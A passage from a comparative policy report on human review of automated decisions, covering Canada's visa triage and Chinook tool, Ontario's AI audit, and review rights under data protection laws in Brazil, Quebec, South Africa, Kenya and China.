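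- Applicants could not see how officers judged them, so they tried to work out the standard from other people's results. One post described a traveller with a four-hour layover in Canada whom an officer refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the traveller had reported C$1,500 for the stop.
- They suspected that nationality, travel history or the office handling the file affected their chances. The AIA mentions testing for bias by gender but does not deal substantially with nationality or wealth.
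- Waiting did harm that the AIA barely counts. One person wanted their parents in Canada for the birth of a child, and others had job offers that could expire.

The posts are good evidence of what confuses some applicants but weak evidence about the software, because the researchers could not tell how the system had sorted any particular application, and people with problems are more likely to post. An officer, not the model, refused the traveller with the layover. The study's argument about delay rests more on the system's design than on the posts. If software speeds up routine applications, it most helps people whose cases were already easy, while complicated cases still wait for an officer. This is plausible, but the researchers could not measure it because they did not have waiting times for each group.

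The rule that only officers may refuse applications protects applicants from refusal by machine, but not from being sorted into a slower queue. They also have no specific right to ask a person to reconsider the sorting.

### Chinook and the Federal Court

Much of the public controversy is about Chinook, a different tool that the department has used since 2018. The tool, based on Microsoft Excel, condenses long application files, which lets officers work much faster. The department says Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers object that officers sometimes rely on the condensed version instead of the full file, and that refusal templates produce reasons with little connection to the applicant's evidence.

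If the lawyers are right, Chinook weakens two elements of adequate review, time and access to information, even though it makes no recommendations. An officer still decides each case but may see less of the file. The visa triage changes which files an officer receives, but not what the officer can see in them.

It is less clear whether the directive covers Chinook. A tool that summarises an applicant's file can fall within its scope, but the case for excluding one that only copies facts into a spreadsheet is stronger. The department's list of technologies includes a tool that consolidates application information into one spreadsheet, which fits Chinook's description. The list gives its AIA as "in progress", even though the department considers that the tool neither makes nor recommends decisions. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook by name in the federal register. They acknowledge that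 it might be listed under another name, but someone who knew only the name "Chinook" from their lawyer would still not find it.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that the Chinook software had made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had decided the application, although software had helped to assemble the material. It held that its role was to assess whether the process was fair and the result reasonable, regardless of whether the department had used AI.

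Under this approach, an applicant does better to challenge the officer's reasons than the software. If an officer ignored an important bank statement, the refusal may be unreasonable no matter what tool the officer used. But the approach makes it hard to challenge a review that was only a formality. If the written reasons are adequate, the applicant would need evidence of how the officer actually worked, and the department holds nearly all of it.

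### No known sanction

No sanctions are publicly known to have been imposed under the directive, although the government's compliance framework allows for measures ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's powers. Bitar and colleagues reported in about 2022 that the Treasury Board Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action over the directive.

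In 2023 the member of Parliament for Hamilton Centre asked every department whether it or any of its staff had breached the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and with what consequences (openparliament.ca, 2023). The member also asked for each algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) and its impact level. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) answered that nobody had found the department or any employee in breach. It also said it had published more AIAs than any other department and had received a perfect score on the directive in the Management Accountability Framework, the government's internal assessment of how well departments are run.

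These answers may be accurate, but they come from the body that oversees the directive and a department that must follow it. A department could also get a perfect score and still have the problems in the visa case, where the department published the required assessment but attached a peer review older than the directive. This evidence is self-report, the second step on the scale from a duty on paper to a remedy.

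The Treasury Board has responded to criticism mainly by revising the rules. After an internal draft described them as too narrow, a spokesperson told The Logic that the department was still exploring the issues and wanted the directive to adapt to changing risks. The 2023 amendments then extended the directive to decisions about the government's own employees, which closed one of the gaps identified in the draft.

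### What an outside audit found in Ontario

Ontario has its own AI directive, which binds provincial ministries and agencies. The province's Auditor General, who is independent of the government, examined its use of AI between January and November 2025. The resulting report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), is much more specific than anything in the federal self-reports.

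Part of the audit covered a service that uses facial recognition to confirm people's identities before they can use government services online. Ontario's directive requires ministries to choose systems trained and tested on representative data. The auditors read the supplier's test reports and found that one test had used 214 people, a group the supplier itself described as "too small". Another had covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either report and had no plan to monitor bias after launch. A questionnaire could easily have missed these problems, because the ministry did have test reports and the problems could be found only by reading them.

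The auditors also examined AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical appointment and write the doctor's notes. A provincial agency, Supply Ontario, had approved 20 suppliers after giving each the same two simulated recordings. Medical evaluators found that:

- 12 of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- 9 invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned;
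- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests.

The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a supplier's score, with no minimum, so a supplier could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved.

Human review was supposed to catch these errors. OntarioMD, which supports doctors' use of technology, had told doctors in its guidelines to check the notes, but the approved systems did not have to make them confirm that they had. The auditors recommended that suppliers add this step. It would create a record and might remind some doctors to look, though a doctor in a hurry can confirm a note without reading it.

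By August 2025, only 1,800 of 55,000 public servants across the government, or 3%, had completed the optional course on responsible use of AI. The ministry had also not decided who would track AI projects after their approval, or how.

An audit requires a public answer, but it does not impose a penalty or give anyone a new decision. The ministry accepted all its recommendations, while Supply Ontario accepted four of its five in full and the other in part. The ministry has since reported that it is testing the identity service with a more diverse group of users and letting people use services in person instead. The auditors have not yet verified those changes and plan to check them in a follow-up report after two years.

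## Review rights in Brazil, Quebec, South Africa and Kenya, 2018 to 2026

Unlike Canada's federal directive, general data protection laws bind private companies, so they are more likely to protect the refused car loan applicant. Brazil, Quebec, South Africa and Kenya all have such laws, with clauses on automated decisions derived from the European ones. All four clauses cover only fully automated decisions, so a lender can try to avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. The clauses differ in what they give the applicant when they apply.

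### How Brazil lost its human reviewer

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (Presidência da República, 2018), originally let people request a review "por pessoa natural" (by a natural person) of fully automated decisions that affected their interests. In December 2018, before the law took effect, President Michel Temer deleted those words through a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law while Congress considers it.

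Congress put the requirement back in 2019, when it made the measure permanent law. The new paragraph required a natural person to do the review, under rules that the data protection authority would write. The authority would have to consider an organisation's nature and size, or how much data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July 2019.

Article 20 still gives people a right to a review, but it no longer requires a person to carry it out. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a notice from the government's IT company, acknowledged that another machine could do it. A bank could therefore review a refused loan application by running it through software again. This might help if the bank had since corrected an error in the applicant's recorded income. But if the data were right and the scoring rules penalized an unusual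 career, a second run under the same rules would produce the same refusal.

### The arguments over the veto

Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) gives Bolsonaro's reasons for the veto. He argued that opening every fully automated decision to human review would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of startups. He also argued that it would interfere with banks' analysis of credit risk, affecting the volume and price of credit and ultimately inflation and monetary policy. The central bank was among the bodies that recommended the veto.

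The duty to review would have arisen only when someone asked, and the authority could have adjusted it for small companies. The argument about inflation depends on a very large number of reviews, but Bolsonaro gave no estimate of how many people would ask or what each review would cost.

Congress debated the veto on 2 October 2019 (Congresso Nacional, *18ª Sessão Conjunta*, 2019). Joice Hasselmann, speaking for the government, said that the cost of hiring reviewers would keep small technology companies out of Brazil. Vinicius Poit, of the pro-market party Novo, described two friends whose program might reach 100,000 people and said they could not check every error. He added that a human could not review some algorithms at all.

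This last point rests on a mistake about what a reviewer has to do. A loan officer can read the applicant's payslips and decide whether the loan is affordable without retracing the software's calculation. The applicant needs such an officer more when nobody at the bank can explain the software's refusal.

On the other side, Orlando Silva of the Communist Party of Brazil argued that people write algorithms and make mistakes that harm others. Silva also expected the authority to treat startups differently. Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso* reported a similar argument from a civil society coalition. The coalition pointed out that errors could come from a system's design as well as its analysis of data, and that companies were already using profiles based on details such as leisure habits and home address to decide who got credit or jobs.

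Celso Russomanno, a deputy who also opposed the veto, argued that the duty would be cheap. He said one person, perhaps the startup's owner, could handle it, because the job was only to correct data that someone had typed in wrongly. His answer to the objection about cost therefore relied on a much narrower right to review.

The Chamber of Deputies voted to override the veto of Brazil's human review mandate by 261 to 163, four votes more than it needed. The Senate voted 40 to 15 in favor, one vote short of the required 41, so the veto stood. An override needs a majority of all senators, so an absence has the same effect as a vote to keep the veto. The session's president had counted 70 senators present, but only 55 voted for or against. It was after eight in the evening, and many senators had gone back to their offices. During the vote, the MDB, a large centrist party, changed its recommendation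 to support the override.

### What Article 20 still does

Brazil's Article 20 covers a broader set of decisions than the GDPR, which requires a legal or similarly significant effect. Under Article 20, a decision only has to affect a person's interests, and the text expressly includes decisions that define a consumer or credit profile. But Article 20 offers a review on request, whereas the GDPR restricts the automated decision itself. Maranhão and a co-author attribute the differences between the two systems to such choices of wording.

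The applicant can also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, but the company may withhold trade secrets. If it withholds them, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

The authority can fine a company that breaches the law up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation, and can suspend its data processing. Bolsonaro had also vetoed the power to suspend processing, but Congress restored it a week before the vote on human review. A bank could be penalised for ignoring a request for review, but it could comply by having software do the review.

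Courts have begun to apply Article 20. In June 2024 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, ruled on a ride-hailing platform's removal of a driver. It held that the driver's profile was personal data and that drivers could request a review of an automated removal. The platform could still suspend a driver immediately for serious misconduct and hear the driver's defence afterwards. The ruling established that Article 20 protects people's work as well as their credit, but it could not restore the words deleted from the article. *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas* (Silva and Silva) notes that the law still does not specify who should carry out the review.

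### Brazil's pending AI bill

Bill 2338/2023, which would regulate AI generally, would bring back human review for some decisions. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 gives people affected by high-risk AI systems a right to human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. This right is narrower than the one in the original Article 20, which covered every fully automated decision that affected a person's interests. A company might also use the reference to the state of the technology to revive Poit's argument that no human can review its system.

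The Chamber of Deputies has been slow to take up the bill. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Motta also wanted to reach an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). Ribeiro was still in charge of the bill in late August (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).

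Ribeiro's role may help human review survive. In the 2019 debate he supported overriding the veto and rejected the objection about cost that he had heard from people in the financial sector. He said it was reasonable for a human to examine a complaint about the misuse of someone's data. That was seven years ago, though, and he now needs a text that both chambers will accept. Unrelated disputes over the bill could also delay it, such as whether AI companies should pay journalists for their work. An advisory council of Congress debated that question in August, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

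A second bill, on the rights of AI consumers, also includes a right to human review of automated decisions. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Committee approval is an early step, so neither bill has yet changed what the loan applicant can demand.

### Quebec's chance to speak to someone

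Quebec reformed its private-sector privacy law in September 2021. Most of the changes took effect on 22 September 2023, according to *Québec Privacy Law Reform*, a guide by the law firm BLG. Lavery, another law firm, lists the new section on automated decisions among the changes that took effect that day.

Section 12.1 of Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993) applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing". It applies however minor the decision, so it covers automated refusals of discounts as well as loans.

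Suppose a finance company in Montreal lets software refuse the car loan. It has three duties:

- It must tell the applicant that the decision was fully automated, no later than when it announces the refusal.
- If the applicant asks, it must disclose the personal information it used, the reasons for the decision and the main factors and parameters behind it. It must also explain the right to have that information corrected.
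- It must let the applicant submit observations to an employee "who is in a position to review the decision".

Unlike Brazil's Article 20, Quebec's section requires companies to disclose the automation without being asked. But it does not expressly require them to mention the chance to submit observations to an employee, so an applicant could learn that software made the decision without learning that they can respond.

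The employee's position is clearer than in many mandates. Someone who can review the decision presumably has the authority to change it, and probably needs access to the file. The Act requires companies to keep the information behind a decision for at least a year, so the file should still exist. But section 12.1 doesn't mention training or time, and doesn't expressly oblige the employee to reconsider the case or answer the applicant. A company might argue that it complied by having a manager read the applicant's letter and file it. A regulator would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would make the opportunity almost worthless to the applicant.

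Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can impose an administrative penalty on a company of up to C$10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Act expressly lists failure to give the notice or the opportunity to submit observations among the breaches subject to this penalty. For offences prosecuted in court, the maximum is C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

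The Commission's best-known decision about an algorithm came in November 2022, before section 12.1 took effect, and concerned a school authority that had used pupils' data to predict who would drop out. The Commission decided the case under the law for public bodies, so it didn't settle how much human involvement takes a company's decision outside section 12.1, or what an employee must do with an applicant's observations.

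### South Africa and Kenya

South African and Kenyan law both start from a right to refuse automated decisions. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) dates from 2013, but most of it took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had a year to comply. Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in November 2019.

| | South Africa: POPIA, section 71 | Kenya: Data Protection Act, section 35 |
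|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing meant to profile someone, with legal consequences or a substantial effect | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or significant effects |
| Exceptions | Contracts, if the person's request was met or safeguards exist; laws or codes of conduct with safeguards | Contracts; laws with safeguards; consent |
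| Notice of the decision | No specific duty in the section | In writing, as soon as reasonably practicable |
| What the person can do | Make representations, with enough information about the system's logic to do so | Ask for reconsideration, or for a new decision that is not solely automated |
| Highest administrative fine | R10 million | KSh 5 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |

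South Africa's exception for contracts treats approvals and refusals differently. If software grants a car loan, the applicant's request has been met, so the lender needs no further safeguard. If it refuses, the lender must let the applicant make representations and explain enough of the system's logic for the applicant to do so. But section 71 doesn't explicitly require a person to consider those representations, and a lender could argue that software may process them, much as in Brazil. The better reading is probably that a person must consider them, because a chance to object means little if no one can respond, though the text leaves room for dispute.

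Kenya's wording is stronger here. The applicant can ask for a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing, and the lender must consider the request, comply with it and report the outcome in writing. The new decision must involve a human, but the Act does not specify how much, so a nominal reviewer might be enough. The applicant can instead ask the lender to "reconsider", but that word does not clearly exclude another automated check. Requesting a new decision is therefore the better option for someone who wants a person to look at the case.

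The South African fines in the table are also harder to impose than they look. A breach of section 71 is not in itself an offence. The Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, must normally issue an enforcement notice first, and can fine the organisation if it ignores the notice. The affected person can separately sue for damages without proving intent or negligence by the organisation. This could be more useful to a refused applicant, although they would still have to prove a loss.

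The regulators' prominent fines have been for breaches of duties other than human review. In July 2023 South Africa's regulator fined the justice department R5 million for not complying with an enforcement notice about its data security. In September 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, the company behind two mobile lending apps, nearly KSh 3 million over its debt collection rather than its apps' lending decisions. The company had used contact details obtained from third parties to send threatening messages and make threatening calls.

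## China's right to refuse decisions made only by machine, from 2021

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. Like South African and Kenyan law, it gives people a right to refuse some fully automated decisions, and it binds private lenders, so it could help the refused car loan applicant. Unlike Kenya's Act, however, the Chinese provision, Article 24, does not require the lender to respond when someone refuses a decision.

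The law defines automated decision-making in Article 73. China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) translates the definition as using computer programs to analyse and assess people's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, and making decisions on that basis. A bank's loan score fits this description.

### The three paragraphs of Article 24

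The first paragraph of Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, official English text) applies to all automated decisions that use personal information. Organisations that make these decisions must make the process transparent and the results fair, and must not set unreasonably different prices or terms for different people. The paragraph is aimed mainly at platforms that use their data on loyal customers to charge them more, a practice Chinese consumers call *shashu*, roughly "fleecing the regulars".

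*从消费者权到个人信息保护* (温 and 朱, 2025) treats this paragraph as the central rule against such pricing. According to the paper, consumers very rarely win these cases, and some sellers now exclude regular customers from promotions instead of charging them more. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges that businesses may be liable if unjustified differences in price or terms harm consumers (Xinhua, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026). The paragraph does not require human involvement, so a bank can comply by having software set fair interest rates.

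The second paragraph covers marketing and "information push", such as news feeds and notifications. An organisation that personalises these must also offer a version that is not based on personal characteristics, or give people a convenient way to refuse.

Only the third paragraph mandates human review. When an automated decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, the person can ask for an explanation and can refuse to let the organisation decide "only through automated decision making".

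The word "only" limits the right to refuse but not the right to an explanation. If a bank has a clerk confirm every rejection, applicants might therefore be unable to refuse the decision but still be entitled to an explanation. The bank could argue that a decision signed by a clerk is not automated at all, and Article 73 doesn't clearly resolve this.

### What the text leaves open

Article 24 does not define a significant effect. A refused car loan probably qualifies and a poor film recommendation does not, but a small cut in a credit limit might or might not. 刘 and 赵 (2024), both from a district court in Shanghai, write in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that the article's third paragraph is too vague for judges to apply consistently. They want courts to examine separately whether the effect was major, whether the explanation was lawful and reasonable, and how much detail the situation called for. This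 would make judgments easier to compare, although judges would still have to decide case by case which effects are major.

The article also does not specify how much human involvement removes the right to refuse, and it mentions none of the four criteria for adequate review. Wang Xixin, a law professor at Peking University, describes the right in *China* (2026) as covering automated decisions "with no human participation". Taken literally, this would mean that the clerk's click is enough to remove the right. But nothing in Article 24 prevents a court from following European regulators and ignoring purely formal participation.

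The most serious gap concerns what happens after a refusal. If a loan applicant rejects a bank's automated decision, the bank could give the file to a loan officer, which is presumably what the legislature intended. But Article 24 doesn't expressly stop the bank from cancelling the decision and closing the application, leaving the applicant without a decision or a loan.

The applicant could cite Article 16 of the Chinese law, which forbids companies to deny someone a service for withholding consent to the use of their personal information, unless the service needs that information. The bank would answer that it cannot lend without checking the applicant's finances. The applicant could agree but point out that a loan officer can check them. The argument is reasonable, but it stretches Article 16, because objecting to a machine's decision is different from withholding consent to the use of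 data.

The Chinese right is broader in one respect than those in the GDPR and the South African and Kenyan laws, which make exceptions for contracts. China's restrictions have no exceptions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025). The applicant can therefore refuse a decision made only by machine even if the bank shows that it can't offer the loan without automation, though this is of little use if the bank may then stop considering the application.

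### A ban or a right that people must claim

If Chinese regulators read Article 24 as a ban, as European regulators read the GDPR's Article 22, every bank would have to involve a person in significant decisions from the start. This would protect people who don't know that software decided their case or that they can object.

Article 24 is difficult to read as a ban on decisions made only by machine. It has no exceptions, so a ban would outlaw instant online credit even for customers who want it, and a legislature that intended such a large change would probably have said so. The article's first paragraph also sets conditions for automated decisions in general, which suggests that they are normally lawful.

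Commentators mostly describe this as a right that the person must claim. Wang Menglu (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, writes that an individual "may object" to a decision made solely by automated means. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), and Wang Xixin also describe a right to refuse. This is the better reading of the text, even though it protects fewer people.

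When someone can use the right is less clear. In the official English translation, a person refuses to let the organisation make the decision by machine, so the Chengdu applicant could ask for a loan officer before the software runs. Prighter's *Article 24*, another translation, says the person can reject "the decision made", which implies waiting for the result. The difference matters most to people who expect a standard form to misrepresent them, such as someone with an irregular income. They would rather have an officer read the file first than try to reverse a rejection.

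### Turning off recommendations is a different right

On 31 December 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and three other departments issued detailed rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. As Wang Menglu explains, the rules cover search results, rankings and software that schedules work, as well as personalised feeds.

Providers must tell users prominently that they use such algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purpose and operation. Users can choose results that ignore their personal characteristics or turn the recommendations off. They can also select or delete the labels the provider has attached to them. If an algorithm significantly affects users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it and take responsibility.

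These choices are separate from the right to refuse a decision. If a lending app has labelled the loan applicant "car buyer", she can delete the label or turn off personalised offers, and the app will stop choosing advertisements for her on that basis. But its software can still score her and reject her when she applies for a loan. To object to that decision, she must rely on the third paragraph of Article 24.

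| | Turning off recommendations | Refusing a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 24, second paragraph; 2022 rules | Article 24, third paragraph |
| Which uses it covers | Personalised content and marketing, however trivial | Decisions with a significant effect, made only by automated means |
| What the company must provide | General content or a way to opt out | An explanation on request; the text specifies nothing after a refusal |
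| Whether a person must take part | No | Probably, if the company still wants to make a decision |

A company can comply with the right in the first column by putting a switch in its settings menu. The right in the second column may require it to employ people, so it has a reason to publicise the switch and keep quiet about the second right.

The 2022 rules also give special protection to minors, older people, workers and consumers. The article on workers matters most to couriers and drivers, whose orders and pay often depend on an algorithm. Under this article, platforms that schedule work must protect workers' pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms they use for orders, pay, working hours, rewards and penalties.

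This duty applies to the design of the system. It could lead a platform to allow more time for every delivery, but it doesn't entitle a courier to have a person reconsider a particular fine or suspension. A courier who wants that would have to use Article 24 and show that the penalty had a significant effect, which should be easier for a suspension than for a single fine.

### The audit measures and national standard of 2025

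The law requires organisations to assess the impact of automated decision-making before using it. They must consider whether the purpose is lawful and necessary, how it could affect people, and whether their safeguards match the risk. China Justice Observer notes that the law doesn't specify whether companies must publish the assessment. Canada's directive, by contrast, requires departments to publish theirs.

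Regular audits are also compulsory, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits* (2025) have set out what they should cover since May 2025. Organisations that handle the personal information of more than 10 million people must carry one out at least every two years. For automated decisions, auditors check whether the organisation:

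- tells people beforehand what kind of automated processing it uses and how it might affect them;
- assessed the impact in advance;
- gives people a convenient way to refuse decisions that significantly affect them, and explains those decisions;
- prevents unreasonable differences in terms based on customers' preferences or habits.

The check on refusals adds to the law because an organisation needs a working channel for them, such as a button or a phone line, to pass. The measures also support the view that Article 24 is a right people must claim, since a channel for refusing would make little sense if the decisions were already illegal. But auditors don't have to check what happens after someone uses the channel, or what a human reviewer does, so a bank might pass with a prominent "refuse" button that closes the application.

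A company can normally audit itself, which is only self-reporting, and the measures don't require it to send the result to the regulator. The regulator can order an audit by an outside agency if a company's activities pose serious risks, may harm many people, or have led to a large data leak. The company then pays the agency, submits the agency's report to the regulator, and corrects the problems. This counts as outside inspection, although the agency has a commercial relationship with the company. The measures limit that relationship by barring an agency from auditing the same company more than three times in a row.

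The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard *Security requirements for automated decision making based on personal information* (2025), GB/T 45392-2025, covers automated decisions in more detail and took effect on 1 October 2025. It is a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it, but regulators and outside assessors can use it as a benchmark. Companies including Ant, Alibaba, Baidu and Ctrip helped draft it, alongside universities, law firms and state research institutes.

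The standard splits automated decision-making into two stages. Software first infers characteristics such as a person's occupation or creditworthiness, then uses them to reach a decision. Mistakes can occur at either stage, so a loan officer who checks only whether the score is below the cut-off would miss an error in how the software calculated the applicant's income.

The standard sets special requirements for decisions about education and job opportunities, credit and insurance, social welfare, and labour relations. This list is probably the best official indication so far of which decisions have a significant effect, but it isn't a definition, because the standard also sets special requirements for marketing and ordinary sales.

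The standard places its requirements for human intervention with the technical requirements for algorithms and covers individuals' rights in a separate part. This suggests a general duty of oversight more than a review of individual cases.

### How far the right reaches the state

Article 33 applies the law to state bodies, except where the law's section on state bodies says otherwise. Wang Xixin argues that Article 24 must bind them in full, because that section has no special rule on automated decisions. On this reading, someone whose welfare claim was rejected by software could demand an explanation and refuse the automated decision, just as a bank's customer could.

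The right has had little practical effect on government so far. Wang knows of no case in which a citizen has sued the state over an automated decision, and the 2025 audit measures exempt state bodies. Wang's main example of public accountability is from Henan province in 2022, where the local government restricted the movements of people planning to protest about a banking fraud by turning their Covid health codes red. After a public outcry, a few low-ranking officials were demoted.

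Wang takes the episode as a sign that the law is more or less powerless against the state. The episode also shows a limit of human review mandates in general. Officials misused the system deliberately, so a right to refuse decisions made only by machine would probably not have helped the protesters.

### Judges may use AI but must decide themselves

Chinese courts have a stricter rule than Article 24. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbid AI to make a judicial decision in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its results only for reference and remain responsible for their rulings. The rule applies whether or not a litigant asks for a human decision.

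The opinions also let users decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. This protects a judge's authority to decide without the software, but it does not clearly entitle a litigant to insist that the judge do so.

The same document promotes AI throughout the courts' work. It encourages tools that review evidence, find similar cases and draft legal documents, partly to reduce judges' workload. A judge who accepts a draft after a quick glance has still formally made the decision, and the document sets no minimum standard for checking drafts.

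They also support software that warns when a ruling departs from the usual approach. Such warnings could catch careless or corrupt judgments, but they might also discourage judges from departing from that approach when a case is unusual. The CNIL has a similar concern about pressures on loan officers.

The court's leadership has kept to the rule. Caixin's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must only assist and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The September 2026 guidance extended the principle to the parties. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that people who prepare court filings with AI must disclose this, check that the laws and cases they cite are real, and take responsibility for what they submit.

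## How China has enforced its algorithm rules, 2022 to 2026

Chinese regulators have acted against hundreds of companies over algorithms and personal data since 2022, but rarely over the right to refuse a decision made only by a machine. Their work on algorithms has mainly aimed to control what recommendation systems show people and to stop platforms from overcharging customers or overworking couriers. Regulators can achieve both aims by making a company change its software, without anyone reconsidering an individual's case.

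### What an algorithm filing discloses

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require some companies to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The requirement covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. Later Chinese rules on generative AI and synthetic media refer to the same filing.

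This filing requirement depends on a service's influence on the public, not on how much a decision affects one person. A video app will normally have to file, but a lender whose software only scores loan applicants might not, even though being refused a loan could affect someone far more than being shown a badly chosen video.

In a filing, a company identifies itself, the service, the type of algorithm and where the algorithm is used. It also provides its own assessment of the algorithm and a description for publication. Companies don't have to report how many people objected to the algorithm's decisions or who dealt with the objections, so filings reveal little about human review. A company that refuses to correct a breach of the filing duty risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is small for a large platform.

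### Inspections and fines over personal data

The personal information law allows much larger fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches. Charles Chao Wang (2025), in *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World*, collected 51 published penalty cases under this law and the Cybersecurity Law from August 2021 to the end of 2023. Local police handled 49 of them and the CAC handled two. Some cases led to more than one penalty:

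| Penalty | Times imposed |
|---|---|
| Warning | 48 |
| Order to correct the problem | 17 |
| Order to suspend business | 11 |
| Fine | 3 |
| Confiscation of illegal gains | 2 |

The three fines varied widely. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, and its chairman and president a million yuan each. CNKI, an academic database, paid 50 million yuan in 2023. A person who had misused other people's identity information on a website paid 30,000 yuan.

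Wang sorted the violations into eight categories, including poor data security, failing to disclose the rules for collecting data, and collecting data without consent. None of the categories concerns automated decisions. The sample is incomplete, since 49 of the cases came from two provinces and others may not publish theirs. But if police or the CAC had penalised a company for ignoring a refusal under Article 24, the case would have been notable enough to publish.

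Regulators correct many more companies by publicly listing apps that break the rules and setting a deadline for changes. Wang counted 1,233 such cases from the industry ministry between 2019 and 2024, including a peak of 486 in 2021. In 2025, national and local regulators issued notices about nearly 4,000 apps, mini-programs and software components, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity*. This count is not directly comparable with Wang's because it covers more regulators and more kinds of software.

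The main violations in 2025 were collecting too much data, demanding too many permissions and forcing targeted content on users. Forced targeting concerns personalised marketing, not the right to refuse an automated decision.

Few of these inspections end in a formal penalty. In a campaign in the city of Changsha, officials handled 79 leads, interviewed 52 companies and made 24 on-site inspections (Dai, 2025, *China Monthly Data Protection Update*). Five penalty cases followed. The four cases that officials described involved a hospital's data leak, missing functions in mini-programs and unauthorised facial recognition.

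Inspection methods probably explain part of this pattern. Regulators in Beijing tested 197 apps remotely in 2025 and found 388 problems. A remote test can show that a parking app collects data without consent, but not whether a loan officer reviewed a rejected application. An inspector would need the lender's internal records, and probably an interview with the officer, to check that.

### Campaigns on content and prices

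The CAC's other main tool is the campaign, a few months when regulators focus on a list of problems and companies check themselves against it. In April 2022, a month after the algorithm rules took effect, the CAC instructed its provincial offices to run a campaign on algorithms. DigiChina translated the instructions in *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022).

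A larger campaign ran from November 2024 to 14 February 2025. The CAC and three other departments, including the police ministry and the market regulator, set five targets, according to the law firm Guantao's *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*:

- feeds that keep showing people the same kind of content;
- manipulated rankings of trending topics;
- harm to delivery riders, drivers and similar workers in pursuit of profit;
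- higher prices for loyal customers;
- services that neglect users' interests, for example those of children and older people.

The five did not include the right to refuse an automated decision. The official checklist for companies covered four points on repetitive feeds: users' choice of interests, the labels attached to users, measures against addiction, and personal information rights. A company could address most of these by redesigning its app.

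Officials had a clear idea of what counted as success on content. At a session on algorithms hosted by the CAC's content bureau in March 2025, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that media outlets had supplied 96% of trending topics on current affairs in 2024. Guangming Online's *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025) reports the figure and describes Weibo's practice of giving extra weight to original posts that media outlets have labelled. This gave established media more influence over what people read, but it was not designed to give people a way to have a human reconsider a decision, and it did not give them one.

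The CAC announced the campaign's findings in May 2025 in a notice about information recommendation algorithms (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*). It addressed prices and working conditions separately the next year. On 3 February 2026, it called in food delivery, ride-hailing and other platforms and told them to start using a trial "negative list" of algorithmic practices to avoid (Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026)).

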